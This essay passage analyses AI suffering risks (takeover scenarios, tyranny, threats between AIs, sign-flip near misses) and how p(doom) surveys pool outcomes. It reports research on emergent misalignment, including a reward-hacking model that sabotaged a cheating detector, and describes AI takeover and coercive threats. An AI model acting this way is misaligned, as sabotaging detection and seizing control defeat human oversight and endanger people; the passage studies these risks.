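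History offers some support for the pessimists. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that almost every past society committed atrocities, often without recognising them as such, and that it would be suspicious if ours did not. Factory farming shows how quickly a new technology can multiply suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the number of land animals killed for meat grew from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

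But the same guide notes that concern for others has widened over time, and that meat grown without animals could end the demand for farming them. It identifies the deciding factor as how practical it is to prevent suffering. Designers will probably make digital workers that don't suffer if that is easy, but some won't bother if it is difficult or makes the systems less useful.

Getting AI to do what people want might not prevent mass suffering. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn about uncontrolled AI that adopts today's values, including our tolerance of factory farming, and makes them permanent. Such a system could expand animal farming or create suffering digital minds as a by-product of other work. Some safety measures might also harm the AI systems they restrain. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey mentioned monitoring and shutdown as possible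 examples.

### Simulations and subprograms run by an indifferent AI

A superintelligent AI that had taken control of the world might cause suffering while pursuing an unrelated goal. The usual example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Daniel suggested that it might run simulations containing conscious beings, to learn more about making paperclips or to estimate its chances of meeting aliens who would interfere. It might also create worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Bostrom calls the harm done to simulated minds "mind crime".

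An AI could simulate the evolution of intelligent life many times over to predict what alien civilisations might be like. If the simulations were detailed enough for the simulated creatures to be conscious, each run could contain millions of generations of hunger, disease and predation. Removing the pain would take effort and could make the results less accurate, so an AI that didn't care about the creatures' suffering would leave it in.

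In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala compared human civilisation with an AI that has nothing like empathy. People often cause suffering when it's the easiest way to get what they want, but many also campaign against it. The AI would have no such opposition.

The AI's simulations could contain an enormous number of minds even if they used only a tiny share of its resources. On the estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds, a billionth of its energy would be enough for 10¹⁶, which is as many people as Bostrom thought might ever live on Earth.

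A superintelligent AI may be able to predict how aliens would behave without simulating their conscious experience. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, because a coarser model needs less computing power and is accurate enough. A superintelligent AI should be very good at finding such shortcuts. But shortcuts work best for systems that people already understand, and a detailed simulation might be the only way to find out what evolution produces under unfamiliar conditions.

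Worker programs raise the separate question of whether intelligence requires suffering. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and evolution's repeated use of it may mean that it's an especially simple way to guide behaviour. Some evidence discussed in the podcast suggests that the useful part of pain can be separated from the bad feeling. People with pain asymbolia notice pain and can report it, but it doesn't bother them. Sotala leaned towards thinking that minds can work without much suffering, but admitted having no rigorous argument for this. The researcher Brian Tomasik has suggested that any negative feedback may involve some suffering, in which case no learning system could avoid suffering entirely, though it might be very slight.

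An AI may therefore have a reason to create minds that suffer, but every step depends on unsolved questions about consciousness and computation. This route also requires the AI to take control first, so it can't be more likely than an AI takeover.

### Permanent tyranny

Dictatorships have always depended on soldiers who are willing to shoot, officials who carry out orders, and a successor who takes over when the dictator dies. AI could end this dependence by watching the population, replacing the police and army, and continuing to enforce the same rules after the founder's death. If one regime gained a large enough lead in AI to defeat every foreign rival, nobody outside it could overthrow it either.

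The economist Bryan Caplan gave one of the few numerical estimates of lasting global totalitarianism in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. These are personal judgments from before modern AI, but they show how much Caplan thought the risk depended on competition between countries. An AI lead that removed this competition would matter as much as any improvement in surveillance.

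Permanent tyranny would cause mass suffering only if its subjects' lives were bad, and many people who lack political freedom still have lives worth living. It would also have to affect enough people for long enough. Ten billion people living under tyranny for a thousand years would live 10¹³ years in total, about three times as many as all humans so far. Even if they were all miserable, it's doubtful that their suffering would vastly exceed everything that animals and humans have endured on Earth. A tyranny that lasted a million years or spread to other planets could cause that much suffering.

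AI might remove some of a tyrant's reasons for cruelty. Rulers have used terror to prevent rebellion and forced labour to enrich themselves. A ruler whose machines did all the work and could stop any revolt would gain little from either. But because the regime wouldn't depend on its people, the ruler would also have no practical reason to keep them healthy or content. Their welfare would depend on what the ruler happened to want.

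### Cruel or fanatical people in control

Some people enjoy causing pain. Psychologists have found that sadists also tend to have traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and keen to gain power. If one of them controlled a superintelligent AI that obeyed orders, they could use it to cause suffering deliberately, and the result could be worse than anything an indifferent ruler would do.

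Far more people want suffering for those they think deserve it. Many believe that serious wrongdoers should suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them, and hostility to outsiders can strengthen this belief. A fanatical regime might class whole peoples as traitors or heretics, and AI could let it keep them alive to continue the punishment. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have regarded eternal torment as just. Accepting that God will punish sinners is very different from wanting to build a hell, but it shows that people can believe in endless punishment without thinking of themselves as cruel.

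Twentieth-century dictators provide clear precedents for cruelty by people with great power, but there is weaker evidence that such people would cause suffering beyond anything in Earth's history. To do that, a ruler would probably have to create new victims or keep existing ones alive for a very long time, and there are few signs that even the worst dictators wanted this. Most murderous regimes wanted to get rid of their victims or make use of them. Still, none of these dictators had the means to cause suffering on that scale, and a single ruler who wanted to would be enough if that ruler's control were permanent.

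This route becomes more dangerous as researchers get better at making AI obedient. Reliable obedience protects people from an AI with strange goals of its own, but not from its operator. Preventing such a catastrophe depends mainly on who controls the most powerful systems, whether anybody can overrule them, and whether the systems would refuse some orders. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this problem may be easier to work on than the behaviour of AI itself, because we understand other people much better than we understand AI.

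### Threats and conflict between powerful agents

Powerful agents might also cause suffering that none of them wants. Suppose one AI cares about the welfare of digital minds, and a second AI wants the first one's resources. The second could threaten to create and torture huge numbers of minds unless the first handed them over. If the first refused, the second might carry out the threat to make its later threats believable. Both would then be worse off than if they had compromised.

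Even highly intelligent agents could fail to reach an agreement that avoids conflict. Political scientists have asked why wars happen when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance to whatever division the war would have produced. One common explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength. Imagine two AIs competing for resources worth 100 units, where each would lose 10 units by fighting, whether or not it won. If both had an equal chance of winning, each would expect 50 − 10 = 40 units from fighting, so either would concede up to 60 to avoid it. But if one secretly had an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 80 − 10 = 70 and would reject an offer of 60. The other AI might not believe its claim to be stronger, because a weak AI would say the same thing.

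Agents also can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. If an AI accepted a smaller share today, its rival might use the larger share to become unbeatable and then demand the rest. An AI that expected this would have a reason to fight at once.

Advanced AI systems might solve both problems. They could let rivals inspect their code, or jointly build a new system to enforce an agreement. It's unclear whether inspections would be reliable, since a system could hide part of itself or change afterward. A single AI might also gain control of everything within reach, in which case it could only come into conflict with distant aliens.

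Training could make conflicts worse by producing vindictive AI systems. In some competitive environments, an agent known to punish anyone who wrongs it does better than a forgiving one, which is one explanation for the human desire for revenge. An AI trained by competing against others might develop the same tendency, and one trained on human writing might copy it. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023, as an example.

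A conflict can cause mass suffering instead of mass destruction only if at least one side cares about suffering, or the other side thinks it does. Threatening to torture simulated people would put no pressure on an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The risk therefore partly depends on whether people succeed in building AI that shares their concerns. The centre supports research on cooperation between AI systems, specifically on why negotiations between them might break down and how to prevent that. This work seems useful whatever one thinks about the worst outcomes, because every side can gain from avoiding conflict.

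### Near misses

Most goals an AI could have would not refer to suffering. But if an AI is built to care about people, a small mistake in describing what's good for them could produce something very bad. Tomasik calls this a near miss and gives two examples. In one, an error reverses the sign of the AI's goals, so instead of maximising *V*, a measure of how good the world is by human standards, it maximises −*V* and fills every galaxy it can reach with the things people hate most. In the other, people ask the AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds with something like severe depression or anxiety.

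The second example is more likely and less terrible. Its suffering is accidental, so each mind would suffer far less than if the AI were seeking the worst possible experiences. Tomasik considers the sign reversal a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can prevent random faults from causing a reversal, and several teams could specify the goals independently to catch human mistakes.

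But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's technical staff about a suspicious email. One of them meant to reply that it was "an illegitimate email" but typed "a legitimate email", and hackers got into Podesta's account. The reply was disastrous because it was almost right, whereas a message of random letters would have done no harm.

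OpenAI made a similar error in 2019, while training a version of its language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the incident. Human raters scored samples of the model's writing, and training was supposed to make high-scoring text more likely. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed a second term that kept the model's writing close to natural English. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the model would have moved away from ordinary language as it was trained toward low scores, but the two errors together left the text fluent. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem when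 it had finished.

The episode shows that competent engineers can miss a sign error, and that the error can produce a working system with the opposite of the intended goal. It is limited evidence about catastrophe, because the output was obviously wrong and the model had no power to resist correction. A similar error would be dangerous only if it stayed hidden until the AI was too powerful to stop, or happened after that point.

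Near misses have an unusual relationship to safety research. If developers made no attempt to teach an AI human values, it would have almost no chance of getting them nearly right. If they succeeded completely, there would be no miss either. The danger is greatest somewhere in between. As a simple illustration, let *a* be the chance that an AI's goals refer to human welfare, and suppose that the chance of a serious mistake in those goals is 1 − *a*. The chance of a near miss is then

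a × (1 − a)

which is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 25% when *a* is one half. Nobody knows the real curve or where current research lies on it, so this isn't an argument for doing less. As Tomasik acknowledges, indifferent AI and perfectly obedient AI could both cause mass suffering in other ways, and successful research could prevent many of them.

He also suggests a calculation in which teaching AI to care about suffering does more harm than good. Suppose the future would otherwise contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering could at best eliminate that millionth, while a sign-reversed one would create the other 999,999 millionths. If the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million, teaching AI to care increases expected suffering. The calculation counts only suffering and assumes that the AI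 would have no other effect, and Tomasik doesn't claim that concern for suffering is harmful overall. But it shows why he favours research aimed specifically at near misses over speeding up or slowing down alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend).

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's principle of separation, under which early systems would contain no description of what makes an outcome worse than death. Designers would give an AI a limited task, such as making a particular material, instead of a full account of human values. If something reversed its goals, it might destroy the material or waste resources, but it would have no information about what people most fear. The proposal suits an AI with a narrow job and a goal its designers can write down. It's much harder to apply to language models, which learn what people love and hate from their training text.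 Developers could still avoid training a model to rank kinds of torment, but they couldn't keep the underlying knowledge out of a model trained on ordinary novels and histories.

### Whether misaligned models are indifferent or hostile

Experiments with language models since 2025 cast doubt on an assumption in much of the older discussion, that an AI with the wrong goals would have goals unrelated to people. The argument was that if designers failed to specify what they wanted, the system would end up with something close to a random choice from all possible goals, and hardly any of those involve suffering.

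In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for tyrants. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

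The same code didn't produce the same broad change in the comparison models, whose training examples showed the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned less from the code than from what kind of assistant would secretly write it. OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a toxic character, and could make the misbehaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting that pattern.

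These models produced text about harming and dominating people, as villains do in the human writing they were trained on, rather than text that was indifferent to people. That makes malice more likely than the random-goals argument implies, because a training failure can push a model towards a character already in its training data. A model that has learned what people value also has the concepts needed for a near miss.

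But the models said hostile things in only some of their answers, and saying that humans should be slaves is much easier than consistently working to enslave them. The OpenAI researchers could also reverse the effect with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. And Betley and colleagues had deliberately trained their models on harmful examples, which responsible developers would try to avoid.

The setup of an Anthropic study more closely resembles how misalignment might arise by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere. Asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of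 the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, which again suggests that the model was drawing conclusions about its own character.

Sabotaging a detector helps a system keep cheating, and doesn't require any wish to hurt people. Together, these experiments weaken the assumption that misaligned AI must be indifferent, but give little reason to expect a stable desire for others to suffer. They are evidence about language models and the characters these models imitate. A much more capable system, trained far more on long tasks, might be less like one of these characters and more like the indifferent maximiser of the older argument.

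### Mass suffering compared with extinction

The sceptical case is that extinction should be far more likely than mass suffering, because nearly all goals would lead an AI to kill people or ignore them. An AI that doesn't care about people would want the matter and energy they use, and would have no reason to keep them alive in misery.

Suppose there's a 50% chance that people succeed in aligning AI, in which case humanity survives, and a 50% chance that they fail, in which case humanity has a 5% chance of surviving. The total chance of survival is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, and alignment succeeded in about 95% of the futures where humanity survives. So if people are still around, things have probably gone well.

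The result depends heavily on the 5%. MacAskill thinks humanity would be more likely than not to survive losing control to AI. If we replace the 5% with 50%, alignment would have failed in a third of the futures with survivors. Not all of those futures would necessarily be miserable, since an AI that kept people alive because it took almost no resources might also leave them reasonably comfortable. A critic of the sceptical argument might add that some aligned systems would be near misses that kept people alive but got something essential to a decent life wrong.

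The calculation also includes only humans. An AI that killed everyone could still run simulations full of suffering aliens, and people who kept control of AI could still exploit digital minds. Sceptics are right that an indifferent AI has little use for suffering people, but it might still have a use for computations that suffer.

Daniel argued that suffering risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI. He agreed that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering, but thought that evil intent accounts for only a small part of the danger. Wars and factory farming show how much suffering people can cause without wanting it for its own sake. His scenarios involve the same technologies as the standard account of AI extinction, plus artificial sentience. He concluded that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not suffering risks should have to explain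 the difference.

Mass suffering usually requires extra steps after an AI takeover. An indifferent AI that has taken over must also run programs complex enough to be conscious, those programs must suffer severely, and there must be an astronomical number of them. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, one takeover in eight leads to mass suffering, and "not much more unlikely" is a fair description. If each has a 5% chance, the figure is one in 8,000. Nobody has evidence that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

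Mass suffering is more likely because AI could cause it by several routes, but adding up their probabilities would overstate the total because the routes share assumptions. Most involve suffering in digital minds, which is impossible if computers can't have experiences. That would leave mainly the suffering of humans and animals. Some routes also exclude others, since an AI can't both obey a cruel dictator and escape human control.

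Published statements about the overall likelihood are mostly comparisons, and they refer to different outcomes:

| Source | Outcome | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government that emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, compared with extinction from AI | "Not much more unlikely" |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering on an astronomical scale, compared with extinction | Comparable probability |
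| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Suffering risks from superintelligent AI | Plausible, but impossible to put a number on |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023 | The worst suffering risks, compared with human extinction | Much less likely |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | Negative net welfare among digital minds ten years after the first | Expected by 20% of 52 experts |

The last row gives a share of experts, not a probability. Caplan's estimate includes tyrannies whose subjects have tolerable lives. None of the rows gives the chance of a future worse than extinction on the whole, which is the number that users of a severity scale with a level for such futures would most want.

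The comparisons conflict less than they seem to. A large and mostly happy civilisation could meet Daniel's definition by mistreating a small fraction of its digital workers. The beginner's guide refers to the worst cases, which need either enormous accidental suffering with little happiness to offset it or an agent that creates suffering on purpose. The guide gives general reasons to think these cases are improbable, including that nobody has observed anything like them and that most intelligent agents would have other uses for their resources.

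Most of these judgments come from people at organisations that exist to reduce suffering risks. They have thought about the subject more than almost anyone else, but people who considered the risks negligible would be unlikely to work there. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes a bias in the other direction, which is that discussions of the future tend to concentrate on extinction and utopia, so other futures are easy to overlook. Daniel noted that people judge probabilities by how easily they can think of examples, and there are no examples of suffering on a cosmic scale. There are no examples of human extinction either, though, so this bias would lower estimates of both risks.

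On the available evidence, Daniel's claim is believable for suffering risks as he defined them, but much less so for futures worse than extinction. In those futures, suffering would have to outweigh happiness overall, and most people and institutions with the power to shape the future would want to prevent that. It seems reasonable to consider such futures much less likely than extinction, but not so unlikely that planners could ignore them. Exploitation of digital minds and permanent tyranny both have historical precedents, and neither requires unusual motives.

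### Whether this is Pascal's wager

Critics sometimes say that worrying about suffering risks repeats the mistake of Pascal's wager by letting a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. The host of the podcast with Sotala describes a modern version of the wager, called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a million dollars and threatens to simulate 10⁴⁰ suffering minds if you refuse. You would be right to refuse, even though multiplying the number of minds by almost any probability gives an enormous expected harm.

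Comparing the case for preventing mass suffering to Pascal's wager is fair only if that case depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 1, extinction 0 and mass suffering −1. A safeguard would lower the chance of mass suffering from 1% to 0.9%, with flourishing taking its place, but would also make extinction 0.01 percentage points more likely and flourishing less likely by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which is twenty times the expected loss of 0.0001. Like the case for buying fire insurance, this calculation doesn't rely on astronomical numbers.

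If the original chance of mass suffering were one in a trillion, and the safeguard again cut that chance by a tenth, the suffering would have to be about a billion times as bad as a flourishing future is good to justify the same sacrifice. The argument would then have the same structure as the wager. Daniel's reply that these worries have a scientific basis is a good answer for the exploitation of digital minds, but a weaker one for a cosmic ray that reverses an AI's goals, because the harm in that case is as large as possible and the probability is little more than a guess.

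Another weakness of Pascal's wager is that a different god might punish the beliefs this one rewards. Some efforts to prevent mass suffering face a similar problem, because they reduce one risk while increasing another. Teaching AI to care about suffering makes neglect less likely, but it makes near misses, in which the AI's values are almost right, more likely. Making AI obedient reduces the danger from its own goals but increases the danger from its operators. Even if the total risk is 1%, that doesn't justify measures that are as likely to raise it as to lower it.

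The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the distant effects of our actions are very hard to predict, so it looks for conditions that might become permanent fairly soon, such as the goals of the first AI able to protect its goals from change. Trying to influence these conditions requires predicting only the next few decades. Measures such as legal limits on mistreating digital minds, or rules that stop one person from controlling the most powerful AI, also have more predictable effects than changing an AI's values.

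## How the top of the scale changes risk estimates

The best-known estimates of AI risk don't give mass suffering a separate probability, and many don't separate human extinction from humans surviving without power over their future. Like the MIT survey's top level, they group together outcomes that people with different values would rank differently.

### What AI researchers estimated

The most quoted risk estimates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among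 five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
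| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each of these figures covers other outcomes as well as extinction. A researcher who expected AI to keep humanity in miserable captivity forever would have raised them as much as one who expected everyone to die. The figures may entirely exclude the suffering of digital minds, because the questions are about what happens to humanity.

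Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" probability represents extinction or disempowerment, since answers to the different questions are close. The medians support this, but the means fit less well. If everyone regarded severe disempowerment as extremely bad, the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes should be about as high as the 16.2% mean for extinction or disempowerment. Some participants may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18%.

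The wording also made the answers logically inconsistent. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the narrower question shouldn't get the higher answer, but it did. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

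Karger's team also asked specifically about extinction. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), according to the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Subtracting these numbers from the AI Impacts figures wouldn't give the probability of disempowerment, because the participants and deadlines were different.

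Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey, later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or the timeframe. Forecasters can reasonably estimate the chance of an outcome without knowing its cause, but the cause matters here because it affects which outcome is likely. For example, an indifferent AI might kill everyone, while an obedient AI under a cruel ruler might keep people alive.

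The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of the old question and reports a mean of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment among people about to attend an event at Harvard. They had chosen to come, and the new version asked about "unimpeded" AI development, so the increase from 16.2% doesn't show that researchers have become more worried.

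Two earlier polls also grouped different outcomes together, though not the same ones, and both would count disasters from which humanity could recover. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

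### What "p(doom)" counts

"P(doom)" is shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that people should drop the term because it can refer to more than a dozen probabilities, such as the chance that AI kills us within ten years or within two hundred, or the chance that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence. King's examples differ in their deadlines and assumptions, but they all involve death, while many published figures don't.

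These numbers reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. The table includes figures from Axios, one from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and one from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

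| Person | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI |

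Amodei's estimate is higher than Hubinger's, but that doesn't necessarily mean Amodei is more pessimistic, because the estimates measure different things. Amodei's includes very bad outcomes short of extinction and has no time limit, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, showed how much the definition of p(doom) matters when he broke down his own view in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. Adding a 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons around the time people built powerful AI gave 20%. The takeover figure, the same 9% and a 15% chance of ruining the future in some other way added up to 46%. Any of these four figures could be called his p(doom). Mass suffering could follow a takeover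 that left people alive, and it could also fall within the 15%, since Christiano gave "permanent dystopia" as an example of ruining the future in some other way.

People also disagree about whether disempowerment is doom. In one of the *quick polls on agi doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents thought it wasn't. The AI Impacts questions, however, group severe disempowerment with extinction. A commenter on *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* noted that "existential risk" also covers moderate but permanent disempowerment. If humans kept the solar system and AI took the rest of the reachable universe, humanity would have lost nearly all its potential, but many people would be content.

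Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say many experts think there is around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. As further evidence of expert concern, they quote the survey's figure for extremely bad outcomes, Bengio's 20%, and Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong". Extinction may account for only part of that probability. Scher and colleagues argue that losing control to AI would plausibly lead to extinction, whereas MacAskill thinks humanity would more likely survive.

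### How much mass suffering adds to the expected loss

A made-up example shows what a pooled figure can hide. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing mass suffering, and humanity flourishes otherwise. Score flourishing at 1, extinction at 0 and mass suffering at −*k*, where *k* is the exchange ratio. Compared with flourishing, extinction loses 1 and mass suffering loses 1 + *k*, so the expected loss is

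0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × (1 + k)

The chance of a top-level outcome is 10.1% whatever *k* is, but the expected loss isn't constant.

| *k* | Loss from extinction | Loss from mass suffering | Mass suffering's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.001 | 91% |

Mass suffering contributes more to the expected loss than extinction does once *k* exceeds 99. In general, this break-even value is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of mass suffering, minus 1. An analyst who considered only extinction would miss very little of the expected loss if *k* were 1, but nine-tenths of it if *k* were 1,000.

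The answer is therefore as sensitive to the probability of mass suffering as it is to *k*. If that probability were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the break-even value would rise from 99 to 999, but the pooled estimate would fall only from 10.1% to 10.01%, a change no survey could detect. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between probabilities this small, so the expected loss would remain uncertain even if *k* were known precisely.

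### A policy that trades one risk for the other

Suppose governments consider putting all advanced AI under a single world authority. This would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, because no rival could build a dangerous system in secret. It would also raise the chance of mass suffering by 0.02 percentage points, because a tyrant might take over the authority and become impossible to remove. The remaining 0.98 points go to flourishing. The policy changes expected value by

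0.01 − 0.0002 × (1 + k)

The policy reduces expected loss only if *k* is below 49. But anyone using a pooled top level would approve it whatever the value of *k*, because the chance of a top-level outcome falls from 10.1% to 9.12%. If *k* is 100, the expected loss rises from 0.201 to about 0.211, so the outlook can worsen even as p(doom) falls.

This result depends only on how much the policy changes each probability. The policy removes 50 times as much extinction risk as it adds suffering risk, so it helps if 1 + *k* is less than 50. Decision-makers could therefore agree about the policy even if they disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 50%.

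They would still need to know how much the policy changes each risk. If the policy raised the chance of mass suffering by 0.1 points instead of 0.02, the break-even value of *k* would drop to 9. If it raised the chance by only 0.002 points, the break-even value would be 499. An official who can't tell these cases apart can't be sure whether the policy is worthwhile unless *k* is below 9 or above 499.

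Pooling can also lead people to reject a good policy. Suppose a safeguard against permanent tyranny lowers the chance of mass suffering by 0.02 points but slows the response to dangerous AI, raising the chance of extinction by 0.5 points. On a pooled scale, the safeguard looks like a mistake because the total risk rises. But it increases expected value if *k* is above 24.

### If missing happiness is no loss

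The calculation changes for an evaluator who accepts the procreation asymmetry. Leaving aside the people alive today, a flourishing future and an empty one both score 0 on a simple version of this view, and mass suffering still scores −*k*.

On this scoring, extinction adds nothing to the expected loss, so reducing extinction risk has no value. The expected loss is now 0.001 × *k*. The world authority changes expected value by −0.0002 × *k*, so this evaluator rejects it for every positive *k*.

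Counting the deaths of people alive today makes extinction bad again. If flourishing scores 0, the deaths of everyone alive score −1 and mass suffering scores −*m*, the policy is worthwhile when *m* is below 50. But *m* could easily be above 50, because it now compares mass suffering with eight billion deaths rather than with the loss of a flourishing future. If each person had 40 years left, extinction would eliminate about 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of life. A trillion beings living in misery for 20 years would suffer for a total of 2 × 10¹³ years, about 60 times as many. If a year of misery is as bad as losing a year of life, the evaluator should still reject the policy, and a longer period of mass suffering would strengthen the case against it.

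Two evaluators could therefore accept every probability in the example and still disagree about the policy, because one thinks extinction destroys something valuable and the other thinks it mainly kills people. More research on AI wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Reporting an estimate when evaluators disagree

The simplest solution is to publish a separate probability for each outcome. A report that gave 89.9% for flourishing, 10% for extinction and 0.1% for mass suffering would let readers apply their own values. It should also include a separate category for humans surviving without power, since people disagree about whether that counts as doom.

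AI Impacts could do this and still compare its results with earlier years. Participants already divide 100% among five kinds of impact. A follow-up question could ask them to divide the share they gave to "extremely bad" among extinction, disempowerment with tolerable lives, and futures in which suffering outweighs happiness. A separate question could cover digital minds. Some of the new estimates would be very small, and such estimates can depend heavily on wording, so the researchers should word the questions in several ways and publish how much the estimates vary.

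An analyst advising a minister on whether to approve the world authority could add the range of *k* over which it helps. "Worthwhile if *k* is below 49" is more useful than a single score because it shows which values would change the recommendation. MacAskill's estimate that bad things deserve four to ten times the weight of good ones would put *k* between 4 and 10 if a mass-suffering future contained as much suffering as a flourishing future contained happiness. The authority would then be worthwhile. On a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, *k* could be astronomically large, and the authority would not be worthwhile.

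Publishing a range doesn't settle what to do when reasonable values fall on both sides of 49. An organisation that needs a single answer could average across moral views, weighting each by how plausible it seems, but it would first have to decide how to compare the views' scores.

### How scaling changes the average

Suppose a government thinks two views are equally likely, one on which *k* is 1 and one on which it is 1,000. If flourishing is 1 and extinction is 0 on both views, the world authority is worth 0.0096 on the first and −0.1902 on the second. The average is −0.0903, so the government should reject the authority.

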